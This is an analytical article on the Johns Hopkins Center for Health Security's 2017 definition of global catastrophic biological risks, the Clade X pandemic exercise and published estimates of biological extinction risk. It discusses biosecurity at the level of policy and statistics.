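# The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and global catastrophic biological risks

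## What the Center is and what its 2017 definition says

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (the Center) is a think tank within the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health in Baltimore. It studies epidemics, biological weapons and other threats to public health, and advises governments on how to prepare for them. In 2017 thirteen of its staff proposed a definition of "global catastrophic biological risks" (GCBRs), which are, roughly, biological events so bad that the whole world acting together could not control them. Other organizations have since adopted the term, sometimes defining it differently.

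The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security opened in 1998. It began under D. A. Henderson, who had led the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate smallpox, according to *Assessing Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (2018), a talk by the Center's Crystal Watson to effective altruists, people who try to work out where money and effort do the most good. The Center's *2018 Annual Report* (2018) says it was the first nongovernmental organization to study how vulnerable American civilians were to biological weapons. Much of its work since then has been aimed at officials. In 2001 it ran Dark Winter, a tabletop exercise (a discussion in which players in assigned roles respond to a fictional crisis as it unfolds) about a smallpox attack on the United States. The Center says Dark Winter strongly influenced the government's decision to buy a national stockpile of smallpox vaccine. It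 also says it helped shape the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006, the main US law on preparing for health emergencies. Both claims are the Center's own, and think tanks tend to overstate their influence.

The definition appeared in *Health Security*, the Center's own peer-reviewed journal, with ten commentaries by outside experts. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization, paid for the Center's work on the subject. In its press release, the Center called this the first working definition of GCBRs, although *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Schoch-Spana, Cicero and colleagues, 2017) mentions earlier definitions based on the number of deaths.

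### Catastrophic risk, existential risk and longtermism

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide, whatever the cause. Nuclear war, climate change and pandemics are the usual examples. Authors disagree about how great the harm must be. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, loosely set the threshold at 100 million deaths. The careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, in *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, sets no number but adds the condition that the risk should endanger humanity's long-term course.

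An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, for example through a collapse from which civilization never recovers. Millett and Snyder-Beattie, however, count only extinction. *The existential risk space of climate change* notes that some scholars treat existential risks as a subset of global catastrophic risks, while others use the two terms as synonyms.

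Longtermism is the view that the effect of our actions on the far future, including people not yet born, is a key moral priority. Longtermists see extinction as different from other disasters because it would also prevent every later generation from existing. The Center's staff, by contrast, came to the subject from traditional biosecurity, according to Watson. She told her audience that some of the events they studied could derail humanity without ending it, though a few might be existential.

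### The definition, element by element

The definition has two sentences. The first covers events in which biological agents "could lead to sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster" that governments, international bodies and the private sector together could not control. The second lists what such an event would cause if unchecked: great suffering, deaths, and lasting damage to governments, international relations, economies, social stability or global security.

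The definition applies the same criteria to a virus whether it jumps from animals to people, escapes from a laboratory, or is deliberately built and released. This is sensible for a definition that officials might use during a crisis, since investigators can take years to establish where an outbreak came from and may never find out.

It is unclear whether a GCBR has to be "sudden". The definition includes the word as a condition, but when Schoch-Spana and colleagues list the characteristics of GCBRs, they write only that such events are "most likely" to be sudden, new and unresponsive to the available medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and diagnostics), which reads like a forecast about typical cases.

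The definition does not quantify "extraordinary" or "widespread". In *Pandemics, Severity, and Context*, one of the ten commentaries, Simonsen and Viboud (2017) wanted a measure of geographic spread. They point out that influenza specialists reserve the word "pandemic" for a new virus that reaches at least two regions of the world. The Center seems inclined to count a pathogen that devastated a single city or country as a GCBR. It insists that not every GCBR is a pandemic, and one of its examples is a large anthrax attack on a major city. Anthrax does not pass from person to person, so the world-scale damage would have to come through the economy and through the changes in trade and security policy that frightened governments might make.

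Schoch-Spana and colleagues call lasting damage to institutions "a defining characteristic" of GCBRs. The definition joins the items on its list with "or", so serious damage to one of them may be enough. The response to an outbreak can also cause the damage. Besides preventing GCBRs and controlling them early, the authors want to stop "highly counterproductive responses" that would turn a manageable outbreak into an economic or security disaster.

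The definition deliberately omits a death toll. Its authors lean toward including events with profound worldwide consequences even if they are not expected to kill millions. Their example is a biological event that damages human fertility, which might kill almost nobody but still drastically shrink the future population. Simonsen and Viboud agree that mortality is too narrow a measure, and cite the brain defects in newborns after Zika infections during pregnancy.

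A year later, Watson said that the Center, as a shorthand, thought of GCBRs as events at the level of the 1918 influenza and above. She put the deaths from that pandemic at 50 to 100 million. That threshold can be read as a count of deaths or as a share of the world's population. The 1918 toll was roughly 3 to 6 percent of the about 1.8 billion people then alive, and the same share of the 2018 population would be 210 to 420 million. Clade X, the Center's 2018 pandemic exercise, had a fictional toll of 150 million deaths, which meets the threshold as a count but not as a share.

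### A test that depends on the defenses

Whether an event meets the definition depends mostly on whether it exceeds the world's ability to control it. This depends on the agent and on the vaccines, hospitals, laboratories and habits of cooperation that exist when the event starts. The same pathogen may therefore qualify only if the world is poorly prepared.

Smallpox, which Watson used to open her talk, shows how widely the effects of one disease can vary. After 1492 it reached the Americas along with measles and other diseases, and over the following century up to 90 percent of the affected native populations died and their societies collapsed. In 1947 a single imported case reached New York City. Health workers vaccinated about 2.5 million people, and the outbreak ended after a handful of further cases. Protection can also decline over time. Simonsen and Viboud ask what smallpox would do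 if it returned now, when most people under 50 have never been vaccinated but hygiene and general health are better, and they find no straightforward answer.

Schoch-Spana and colleagues, writing when HIV had killed about 35 million people, conclude that its status depends on place and time. Drugs and strong health systems had largely contained the virus in richer countries, while sub-Saharan Africa, with nearly 70 percent of the people living with it, had suffered deep damage to its economies and family structures. This makes the word "collective" hard to apply, because the world as a whole had effective treatment but did not get it to everyone who needed it. HIV was controllable once the drugs existed if "capability" means what humanity could do with the tools it has, but in much of the world it was not if the word means what governments and companies can be expected to do.

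Watson's summary of the definition differs on this point. In her version, an event must quickly exceed the "normal capabilities" of governments and the private sector. That standard is much easier to meet, because many epidemics overwhelm normal arrangements before an extraordinary effort brings them under control.

A relative test has an advantage for policy: better preparation, such as an improved vaccine or a faster way of making one, can take a pathogen out of the GCBR class even if the pathogen doesn't change. The drawback is that after a successful response, nobody can be sure the event would otherwise have become a catastrophe, so the money spent on preparation may look wasted.

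A list of dangerous agents therefore cannot settle which ones qualify. The Center drew this conclusion in *The Characteristics of Pandemic Pathogens* (2018), for which its researchers interviewed more than 120 technical experts. Preparedness work relied mostly on a historical list, which officials had assembled from old biological warfare agents, political considerations and recent outbreaks. Such a list leaves out anything unknown or without precedent. The researchers did not want to abolish lists, but they warned against treating them as permanent. The project's leader, Amesh Adalja, argued in the Center's *Study by Center for Health Security identifies characteristics of microorganisms* (2018) that preparedness should not be "exclusively wedded to historical notions".

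### Three pandemics put to the test

Applying the elements one at a time to three well-known pandemics shows where the definition gives a firm answer and where it does not. The COVID-19 figure is the World Health Organization's estimate of excess deaths (deaths beyond the number expected in normal years), which *For the Good of the Globe* (Johnson, 2024) gives as around 15 million for 2020 and 2021.

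| Element | 1918 influenza | 2009 H1N1 influenza | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Natural | Natural | Disputed, but any origin counts |
| Sudden | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Extraordinary | Yes: 20 to 100 million deaths, depending on the estimate | No: about 284,000 deaths | Probably: about 15 million excess deaths in two years |
| Widespread | Yes | Yes: 20 to 30 percent of people infected | Yes |
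| Beyond collective control | Yes | The spread was, the harm was not | The spread was, the harm only in part |
| Lasting damage to institutions | Doubtful | No | Unclear |

The 1918 influenza is Watson's benchmark, and Simonsen and Viboud call it the most recent global event that fulfills the definition. The Center is more hesitant in its 2017 paper, writing that the pandemic has the characteristics of a GCBR by several measures, but that its effects on governments, society and economies did not last. If sustained damage is a defining characteristic, the event that marks the Center's informal threshold does not fully meet its formal definition. The Center adds that a similar virus could qualify today, because travel is faster and modern cities depend on just-in-time supplies and on staff who turn up to run the power grid and water system. Whether it did would depend, in the Center's view,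 on the speed and character of the world's response.

The 2009 H1N1 pandemic does not meet the definition, and nobody in this debate argues otherwise, but it fails only in hindsight. Early reports from Mexico suggested a high fatality rate, and health authorities worried about 100 million deaths or more. Experts also feared that countries would wreck the world economy by taking increasingly drastic steps to protect themselves. The definition covers events that "could" lead to disaster, and on the evidence available in the spring of 2009, this one could. Within six months it was clear that the virus was no deadlier than seasonal influenza. Schoch-Spana and colleagues classify the pandemic by how it turned out rather than by how it looked when governments had to act.

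The same pandemic shows that the word "control" is ambiguous. Palmer, Tiu and colleagues (2017) observe in *On Defining Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, another of the commentaries, that the world failed to contain the 2009 virus because of poor vaccine delivery and other weaknesses in public health. If control means stopping the spread, H1N1 was beyond control, and so is almost every influenza pandemic. The condition separates catastrophes from ordinary pandemics only if control means keeping the harm within bounds.

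COVID-19 is hard to classify. The virus spread to every inhabited continent and governments together failed to stop it, but vaccines arrived within a year and prevented a great many deaths. Johnson blames part of the harm on poor international coordination, so, as with HIV, the world may have had more capability than it used. Economic losses ran to trillions of dollars, but world output was growing again in 2021 and governments mostly avoided collapse. Damage to schooling and to trust in health authorities, along with public debt, may last longer and is harder to measure. COVID-19 clearly does not meet Watson's shorthand, since 15 million deaths is well short of 50 million. It probably does not meet the full definition either, but only because of the last element, and someone who gave more weight to the political aftermath could reasonably disagree.

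The closest thing to an official verdict on whether COVID-19 was a GCBR comes from the GHS Index, which the Center helped create and which scores countries on their readiness for epidemics. The index's *Bigger than COVID-19* calls the pandemic a "warning shot" and describes GCBRs as having outcomes "orders of magnitude greater". That standard excludes COVID-19 and much else. Two orders of magnitude above COVID-19's two-year toll of 15 million deaths is 1.5 billion, whereas Watson's threshold, read as a number of deaths, is only three to seven times the COVID-19 toll. The 1918 influenza would hardly qualify either in absolute deaths, though the share of the world's population it killed was some 14 to 29 times the share COVID-19 killed in those two years.

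### Objections, and the case for a broad definition

Palmer and colleagues at Stanford University complained that the Center "stops short of decisively classifying" its own examples, and the table supports their complaint. They trace the difficulty to the broader concept of global catastrophe. Some scholars hold that epidemics are the only global catastrophes in the historical record, while others hold that no epidemic has been bad enough to count. Palmer and colleagues propose specifying the catastrophic outcomes more exactly and attaching measures to them, including defining what it means to alter the course of human existence.

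They also object to "sudden", because a catastrophe could build up slowly. For instance, a population's health or genes could be gradually damaged without anyone noticing until the damage was far advanced. The objection is sound, and the Center's own examples support it. HIV was in its fourth decade when the paper appeared, and a loss of fertility might take years to show up in birth figures. The definition would lose little if it treated suddenness as a prediction about the typical case, as the paper already partly does, and this would fix the problem.

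A related worry is that several small events, each of which might be manageable alone, may add up to one catastrophe. Palmer and colleagues imagine outbreaks that recur in different places, attacks with several agents at once, or a biological event that coincides with a cyberattack. The definition can cover such cases more easily, because nothing in it prevents treating a linked series as a single event. Watson did so in 2018 when she listed a series of bioterrorist attacks among the scenarios with catastrophic potential. Unconnected events that happen to coincide are harder to cover.

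The Stanford group still accepted the definition's breadth. They agreed that an "encompassing focus" was warranted because nobody knows which biological risks, alone or together, could lead to long-term disaster. They also thought that describing what drives the risk can show where to intervene, even without exact thresholds.

The history of influenza provides a stronger argument for leaving out a number. Simonsen and Viboud recall that early observers overestimated the severity of the 2009 pandemic, whereas the first wave of 1918, in the summer, was so mild that anyone measuring it then would have badly underestimated the autumn wave. A death threshold can classify events only after the deaths have occurred, which is too late to help anyone decide what to do. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who wrote another of the commentaries, similarly argued that if one biological event kills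 100 million people in the next 50 years, there is a good chance that nobody will recognize its scale at the start.

The Center's aims were modest. Its director, Tom Inglesby, told the trade outlet ContagionLive that many of his colleagues had sensed that global catastrophic biological risks (GCBRs) existed but that the profession had not "put a name to them" (*A Global Catastrophic Biologic Risk by Any Other Name*). A loose definition is good enough for starting a discussion and directing research money. It is much less useful for estimating how likely a GCBR is, because two people who give different probabilities may have different events in mind.

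That has already begun to happen, even inside the Center. For *Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases*, Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues (2019) interviewed 44 experts during 2017 and found that they shared no ready definition. The report defines a GCBR more briefly than the 2017 paper, as a biological development that could harm the human species as a whole or "radically change the course of human civilization", and omits the test of collective control. *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Yassif, Korol and Kane, 2023), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, sets a higher threshold of severe damage to civilization that might jeopardize its long-term survival. The 1918 influenza comes close to meeting the Center's 2017 definition but falls far short of this threshold.

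## The Clade X exercise and the Center's advice on presenting the risk

A definition alone rarely persuades officials to spend money, so the Center also used a story to present the idea of a GCBR. On May 15, 2018, at a Washington hotel, it ran Clade X, a one-day tabletop exercise about a pandemic that grows into a global catastrophe. Ten players acted as US government leaders in simulated meetings of the National Security Council, which advises the president on security and foreign policy. Most had held senior posts themselves. Julie Gerberding, a former head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, played the CDC director. Another player, Susan Brooks of Indiana, was a sitting member of Congress. Nearly 150 invited guests watched in person, and anyone else could watch a livestream on Facebook.

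According to the Center's web page *Clade X*, the scenario and the inputs that experts used to model its effects were fictional. The exercise therefore doesn't show how likely such a pandemic is or how many people it would kill. The designers tested decisions by putting experienced people in a bad situation with poor information and letting them find out which tools they lacked.

### The scenario

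In the story, a splinter of a group called A Brighter Dawn, which wants to shrink the human population, releases an engineered respiratory virus. According to Business Insider's *A leading medical institution created a simulation*, the designers modeled the group largely on Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995.

According to the slides that the Center showed the players (2018), each person infected with the virus infects two or three others. About half of the patients become only mildly ill but can still spread the virus. About 20 percent of the rest, or a tenth of everyone infected, die even with good care. No vaccine or effective drug exists.

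| Meeting | Cases and deaths worldwide | What the players had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| May 15 | More than 400 cases, 50 deaths | Whether to suspend flights from Germany and Venezuela, and whether to send 750 medical staff to Venezuela |
| June 1 | About 5,000 cases, 630 deaths | How evidence of an attack changes the response, and whether the president should take over a quarantine in Massachusetts |
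| June 17 | About 34,000 cases, 7,400 deaths | What to do about hospitals that refuse patients, and whether to send troops to Jordan |
| September 15 | About 8.7 million cases, 3.1 million deaths | Who gets the first vaccine |

One typical dilemma was whether to ban flights. About 40,000 people a week traveled from Germany to the United States, trade between the two countries was worth $170 billion a year, and a ban would violate international health and trade agreements. But 65 percent of the fictional public wanted one, and Australia, China and Singapore had already barred travelers. The fictional president suspended travel for four weeks. By the next meeting, about two weeks later, doctors were reporting the first suspected American cases anyway.

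By September a company has a promising vaccine but can make only 5 million doses a month at first. The players could give priority to workers who keep society running (29.5 million people), to those most likely to benefit, such as the old and the very young (85 million), or to the winners of a lottery. At the starting rate and one dose per person, vaccinating the first group would take about six months and the second about seventeen.

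### The death tolls

By the last meeting, the simulated pandemic had killed 3.1 million people, only 3,543 of them in the United States. An epilogue raised the toll to 150 million, including 15 million Americans. The Center's press release, *Clade X pandemic exercise highlights policies needed* (2018), places these deaths "within a year", while Business Insider gives 20 months of simulated time and 15 to 20 million American deaths. The longer period fits better with Scientific American's *Two Decades of Pandemic War Games Failed to Account for Donald Trump* (2020), which describes more than 20 months passing before a vaccine is available.

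The 900 million deaths that many newspapers reported were not the result of the exercise. Eric Toner, the physician who designed it, told Business Insider that a disease like this could kill that many people if attempts to make a vaccine kept failing. The world had about 7.6 billion people in 2018, so 150 million deaths would be about 2 percent of the population and 900 million about 12 percent. Twelve percent is two to four times the share that the 1918 influenza killed, based on the higher estimates of its death toll.

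Toner's figure of 900 million deaths requires a higher fatality rate than the one in ten on the slides. In the simplest model of an epidemic, the share *z* of a population that eventually catches the virus satisfies *z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*), where *R* is the number of people each case infects at the start, when nobody is immune. An *R* of 2 gives 80 percent and an *R* of 3 gives 94 percent, or 6.1 to 7.1 billion people in 2018. If a tenth of them died, there would be 610 to 710 million deaths. Reaching 900 million requires a fatality rate of 13 to 15 percent. That is reasonable within the scenario, where the death rate climbs quickly wherever hospitals fail, but it means that the figure depends on hospitals failing as well as vaccines.

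The American toll is also odd, because the United States had about 4 percent of the world's people but suffers 10 percent of the deaths in the scenario. To reach that share, American deaths must multiply more than 4,000 times from the September figures, while deaths worldwide multiply about 50 times. The Center may have chosen this toll because it was trying to persuade Washington. Still, COVID-19 made a lopsided American toll look less far-fetched. By August 2020, Scientific American put the deaths at around 650,000 worldwide and more than 150,000 in the United States.

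The Center describes the virus as "moderately contagious and moderately lethal". This choice was largely meant to illustrate Toner's view that a catastrophe on this scale would not require a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. He gave Clade X roughly the properties of SARS, which infected more than 8,000 people in 2002 and 2003 and killed about a tenth of them. SARS patients were not very contagious until they were seriously ill, so the virus spread mostly in hospitals and health workers could stop it, though Toner thinks they also had a great deal of luck. Clade X, by contrast, spreads in ordinary life. Toner added that a similar virus could just as easily emerge naturally and would call for much the same response, so most of the policy lessons do not depend on terrorists having released the virus.

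### The policy goals and what came of them

At the end of the day the Center presented six goals for the United States:

- Develop the ability to make vaccines and drugs for new pathogens within months, not years.
- Build a strong and lasting global health security system.
- Build a national public health system that can manage a pandemic.
- Plan how to use all of the country's health care resources in a catastrophic pandemic.
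- Adopt an international strategy for research that increases pandemic risks.
- Prepare the national security community to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks.

These goals were on the slides, and the Center published them the same day, so they can hardly be findings from the players' discussion. It seems fairer to read Clade X as an argument the Center had already settled on and used the scenario to illustrate.

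COVID-19 emerged less than two years after Clade X. The exercise's designers had anticipated a travel ban that did not fully work, spread by people with few or no symptoms, shortages of supplies, overwhelmed hospitals, and federal and state leaders who contradicted each other. They did not anticipate the failure of testing. In the exercise, the CDC has a test by the first meeting, but the kits that the real CDC began sending to health departments in February 2020 did not work. None of the big pandemic exercises explored what would happen if the White House sidelined its own public health agency.

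Jeremy Konyndyk of the Center for Global Development, a think tank, told the magazine that biosecurity experts often overlook the "middle game" of an outbreak. They know what to do at the start, when a country can contain a few cases, and at the end, when it has a vaccine. In between, somebody has to spend months testing people, tracing their contacts and quarantining them. Clade X dramatized this middle period, but people mostly discussed vaccines afterward. The Center's third and fourth goals do address it, so the criticism applies more to what people took away from the exercise than to the Center's list.

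The Center worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and two global health organizations to run a shortened version of Clade X for congressional staff, as NTI's *Risky Business* describes. In January 2019 it ran another for a commission at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The players included three members of Congress and two senior health officials. According to CSIS's *Clade X Pandemic Simulation Exercise* (2019), much of the discussion was about the need to renew the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act.

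Congress renewed that law in 2019, but there is little sign that Clade X was the reason. The law was due to expire in September 2018, so Congress had to deal with it anyway. Brooks was leading the renewal in the House when The Reporter (2018), a local news outlet in Indiana, mentioned that she had recently played in the exercise. In her opening speech for the bill, printed in the Congressional Record's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness and Advancing Innovation Act of 2018* (2018), she credited a biodefense panel's 2015 blueprint as the "roadmap" and did not mention Clade X. She traced her interest in the subject to a hoax anthrax letter her office received in 2001. The House passed the bill again about three weeks before the CSIS session (American Hospital Association, *House passes legislation to reauthorize preparedness programs*, 2019).

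The law's authorization lapsed again at the end of 2023 (Reiling, 2026, *Twenty years of PAHPA modernization through reauthorization*). In February 2026 the American Society for Microbiology was still sending in suggestions for a new version (ASM, 2026). When Inglesby, the Center's director, testified to Congress about the law, he asked for faster vaccines and better-prepared health systems, much as the Center had in 2018 (Inglesby, 2023). Dark Winter may have had more influence, but the attacks of 2001 came within months of it, and Inglesby gives them part of the credit. J. Stephen Morrison, who welcomed the players at CSIS, later wondered whether exercises alone can ever get governments to pay, or whether people have to live through an epidemic first.

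### What 44 experts thought a GCBR was

While preparing Clade X, the Center was also studying how to talk about such risks. Five of the study's six team members worked on both projects. Schoch-Spana and colleagues published the results in 2019. In 2017, they had interviewed 44 experts from 11 countries and 19 disciplines about what a GCBR is, how to prevent or contain one, and how to persuade others to care. In the spring of 2018, they interviewed 20 more people, most of whom had helped raise the alarm about nuclear winter, bioterrorism or climate change.

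The experts' examples reflected their lack of a shared definition. Most thought first of natural pandemics such as the 1918 influenza and the Black Death. Some included malaria, dengue and HIV, which kill millions of people slowly, and others included diseases of crops or bees that could cause famine. Several suggested the West African Ebola epidemic, which killed around 11,000 people. At the other extreme, one expert wanted to reserve the word "existential" for events with at least 5 billion deaths.

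The study describes a GCBR as a threat to the human species or to the course of civilization, which is closer to existential risk than the 2017 definition is. That description does not seem to have come from the experts. Before asking them what a GCBR was, the interviewers described global catastrophic risks in general in almost the same words, taken from earlier writing on the subject. The difference matters for Clade X because a pandemic that kills 2 percent of humanity and brings down several governments plausibly fits the 2017 definition, but whether it would radically change the course of civilization is much less clear.

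The experts who named engineered pathogens thought them more likely than natural ones to cause a permanent loss of population or of human potential. They argued that humanity has adapted and moved on after every natural pandemic so far. Some added that a very deadly natural pathogen tends to kill its hosts before they can pass it on. Both arguments have some force. The first is true of the species as a whole, though many native societies in the Americas never recovered from smallpox and measles. The second has exceptions, such as smallpox, which killed roughly three in ten of the people it infected and still spread for centuries.

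### Rain in Florida, and the case for the word "pandemic"

Most of the experts thought that preparing for ordinary outbreaks also prepares the world for the worst ones, because the same laboratories, health workers and surveillance systems would have to deal with both. This was also their preferred argument for preparedness, since a government that doubts it will ever face a catastrophe may still pay for something that helps against cholera or malaria now.

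A minority disagreed. One expert compared readiness for a "rainy day in Florida" with readiness for a major hurricane, and warned that if catastrophic risk came to look routine, nobody would fund preparations for it or take it seriously. This objection is partly about politics and partly about capacity, and experience since then gives some support to each side. Taiwan lost more than 70 people to SARS in 2003, held outbreak exercises every year afterward, and had only seven COVID-19 deaths by August 2020. The United States had excellent laboratories and ranked first in the GHS Index in 2019, but was among the countries that COVID-19 hit hardest. Clade X supports the minority on capacity, because in its scenario every high-level isolation unit in the country was full when the United States had 63 cases.

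The experts were mostly critical of the term "global catastrophic biological risk". They called it long, alarming and hard to translate, and some thought it had a "first-world problem quality", because it seemed to overlook the diseases that already kill many people in poor countries. Schoch-Spana and colleagues therefore advise advocates to use "pandemic" instead. People everywhere know the word, and it can cover both the inevitable next influenza pandemic and the possible release of an engineered pathogen.

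They also advise against extreme scenarios, which can make people feel helpless. They recommend that advocates describe a problem that is "grave yet tractable" and offer solutions. The bioterrorism experts had called this approach "hurt 'em and heal 'em", and climate campaigners said they had learned the limits of doom and gloom. The astronomer Carl Sagan took the theory of nuclear winter to a popular magazine two months before the scientific paper appeared, and some colleagues accused him of picking the most extreme models.

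The evidence for this advice is thin. It consists of the 44 experts' opinions and the 20 later interviews, mostly with advocates looking back on their own campaigns. The study did not test any message on an audience. The nuclear winter example could even support the opposite conclusion, since the frightening version reached the United Nations and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who said it had influenced his nuclear policy.

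Clade X followed the advice fairly closely, using a moderate virus and ending with six goals, but the coverage was not moderate. One Australian headline was "How a virus attack just ended the world (sort of)". Journalists focused on the figure of 900 million deaths, so advocates who choose a moderate scenario cannot count on the public hearing about that scenario.

A more serious problem is that the people who do listen may overlook the worst cases. The word "pandemic" doesn't fit several of the Center's own examples well, such as an anthrax attack on one city or a slow loss of fertility, and since 2020 it probably makes most people think of COVID-19. Schoch-Spana and colleagues recognize part of this danger, and warn that thinking only of natural outbreaks could leave society "flatfooted" against engineered ones. Their advice on scenarios has a similar problem, because a government that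 plans for 150 million deaths is assuming that a vaccine will eventually work and may never consider what it would do without one.

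## How the definition differs from a focus on human extinction

A pandemic on the scale of Clade X would plausibly meet the Center's 2017 definition, yet about 98 percent of humanity would survive it. Longtermists tend to worry more about the remote possibility of human extinction. Their reasoning owes much to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared a catastrophe that kills 99 percent of people with one that kills everyone. The second is only slightly worse if only the present generation counts, but it is far worse if future people count equally, because survivors of the first could have descendants for hundreds of thousands of years.

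Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie applied this argument to biology in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, which appeared in the same issue of *Health Security* as the Center's definition. They sort biological threats into six levels of severity: incidents, events, disasters, crises, global catastrophic risk and existential risk, by which they mean extinction. An incident kills at most tens of people and happens about once a year. An event, with up to thousands of deaths, has a 10 percent chance of happening in any year, and a disaster, with up to tens of thousands, has a 1 percent chance. These frequencies come from the history of bioterrorism and biological warfare, which has no examples of the highest levels.

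### Whether disease could kill everyone

Millett and Snyder-Beattie concede that there are good reasons to doubt that a disease could cause human extinction. It would have to reach remote populations, kill even people with rare genetic resistance, and overcome detection, treatment and other countermeasures. Evolution may also lower the risk, through the trade-off between killing hosts and spreading that some of the Center's experts mentioned.

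They reply that disease has occasionally wiped out species, mostly amphibians but also a rat species on Christmas Island, and has nearly wiped out some human societies. The Western Abenaki of North America lost 98 percent of their population to European diseases. No known disease combines the highest lethality, the widest reach and resistance to every countermeasure, but each trait exists separately, and advances in biotechnology might let someone combine them. The authors know of no evidence that a state weapons program has tried to build something that could end humanity.

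The reply shows that extinction is conceivable, but the historical examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Two percent of today's world population would be about 160 million people, more than enough for the species to survive. The case therefore depends mostly on engineered pathogens, for which there is little historical evidence.

### Three rough estimates

The first estimate in the paper comes from an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risk. The median estimate was a 2 percent chance of human extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100, and a 0.05 percent chance from a natural one. The question was the right one, but the answers were guesses by people who had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophe, and nobody had tested how well they judged probabilities.

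The next estimate starts from the risk of accidents in laboratory research on potentially pandemic pathogens. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific had estimated a 0.002 to 0.1 percent chance per year that such an accident in the United States would start a global pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to include other countries. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction or permanent collapse, which gives between 1.6 and 80 chances in 100 million per year. Some evidence supports the early steps, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie themselves call the one-in-10,000 figure "somewhat arbitrary", and the result is proportional to it.

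The last estimate uses a power law, in which each tenfold increase in the size of an attack divides its probability by a constant factor. For terrorism with biological or chemical weapons that factor is about three, so the chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is 5 billion to the power of −0.5, or about 14 in a million. If there is one attack a year and a tenth of attacks that large lead to extinction, the risk of extinction is 1.4 in a million per year. A similar calculation for biological warfare gives 0.5 in a million.

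This requires the pattern to hold far beyond anything observed. The deadliest bioterrorist attack in the authors' data, the 2001 anthrax letters, killed five people, a billionth of 5 billion. The authors also seem to mix injuries with deaths. Their example of an attack with more than 1,000 casualties is Aum Shinrikyo's, but the group's sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed only about a dozen people.

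The authors admit that all three estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, but argue that this is not reassuring. If a model estimates a risk at one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that the model is wrong and the true risk is one in a thousand, the overall risk is about 11 in a million. About 10 of those 11 come from the chance that the model is wrong. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on how likely the error is and how large it would be, and nobody has good evidence on either.

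### What it costs to save a year of life

To compare spending on different risks, Millett and Snyder-Beattie calculate

cost per life-year saved = C / (N × L × R)

where C is the amount spent, N is the number of events expected in a century, L is the number of life-years lost in each event, and R is the fraction of the risk that the spending removes. For events short of extinction, they count 50 life-years for each death.

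They set C at $250 billion, their estimate of what it would cost to bring the world's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards and keep them there for a century. They assume this spending would reduce ordinary biological risks by 20 percent, a figure adapted from a World Bank estimate for pandemics. They assume it would reduce the risk of extinction by only 1 percent, because anyone who designed a pathogen to kill everybody would probably design it to overcome medical countermeasures.

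The life-years lost in an extinction are enormous. If 10 billion people would otherwise have lived at any one time for 1.6 million years, roughly as long as *Homo erectus* lasted, the loss is 1.6 × 10^16 life-years, which the paper's table rounds down to 10^16. With the survey's 2 percent risk, the calculation is

$250 billion / (0.02 × 10^16 × 0.01) = $0.125 per life-year.

Reducing extinction risk costs $31 to $1,600 per life-year under the laboratory estimate and $18 to $50 under the power law. Preventing "disasters" costs at least $250,000 per life-year. The paper concludes that reducing extinction risk is at least 100 times as cost-effective as standard biosecurity work.

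### The missing row

The paper's cost table includes disasters, with at most 100,000 deaths, and extinction. It has no row for crises or for global catastrophes, which are the Center's main focus.

An illustrative row, with numbers that are not from the paper, can fill the gap. Take a pandemic that kills 150 million people, as Clade X did, and assume that it has a 10 percent chance of happening in a century. With 50 life-years per death and the paper's 20 percent reduction in risk, the cost is

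$250 billion / (0.1 × 150 million × 50 × 0.2) ≈ $1,700 per life-year.

That is more than a hundred times cheaper than preventing a disaster. Preventing extinction still looks better on the survey and power-law figures, but the two are nearly tied on the most pessimistic laboratory figure, $1,600.

If we leave out future generations and count only the 7 billion people alive in 2017, again with 50 years each, the survey-based cost of reducing extinction risk rises to between $3,600 and $143,000 per life-year, so the pandemic is the better target. The upper figure deserves little weight because it uses the survey's 0.05 percent risk from natural pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie treat the two survey answers as the ends of a range, although the answers concern different hazards.

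When the authors discount future benefits by 5 percent a year, their survey-based cost estimate is $1,300 to $52,000. They conclude that even policymakers with short time horizons should concentrate on the worst cases. But they are again comparing extinction with attacks that kill at most 100,000 people.

The ranking therefore depends on whether future generations count, on the probabilities, and on how far ordinary health measures reduce extinction risk, which gets the least attention. Using the survey's 2 percent estimate of extinction risk and counting only people now alive, extinction and the illustrative pandemic would rank equally if better health systems removed just over 2 percent of the extinction risk instead of 1 percent. No data support either figure for how much of the risk health systems would remove.

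In every row, the money goes to better health systems, so the formula compares different reasons for the same spending. The ranking of these reasons affects spending only when a measure helps much more against one kind of event than the other.

### Estimates since 2017

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from biological causes at about 3.3 percent over the next century, a much higher figure than most. He counts a permanent loss of humanity's potential as existential, as well as extinction.

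The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, asked about extinction alone and defined it as a fall in the world population below 5,000. Bridget Williams and the institute report a median estimate of 1.01 percent by 2100 from experts on biological risk and 0.012 percent from superforecasters, who have an excellent record on short-term predictions. The experts' figure is 84 times as high, but it comes from only seven people, and the organizers had recruited partly among people who study existential risk. The superforecasters' record may not carry over to questions about 2100. Neither group wrote down its reasons, because the organizers kept these questions out of the main tournament out of concern that a debate about how to kill everyone might help someone do it.

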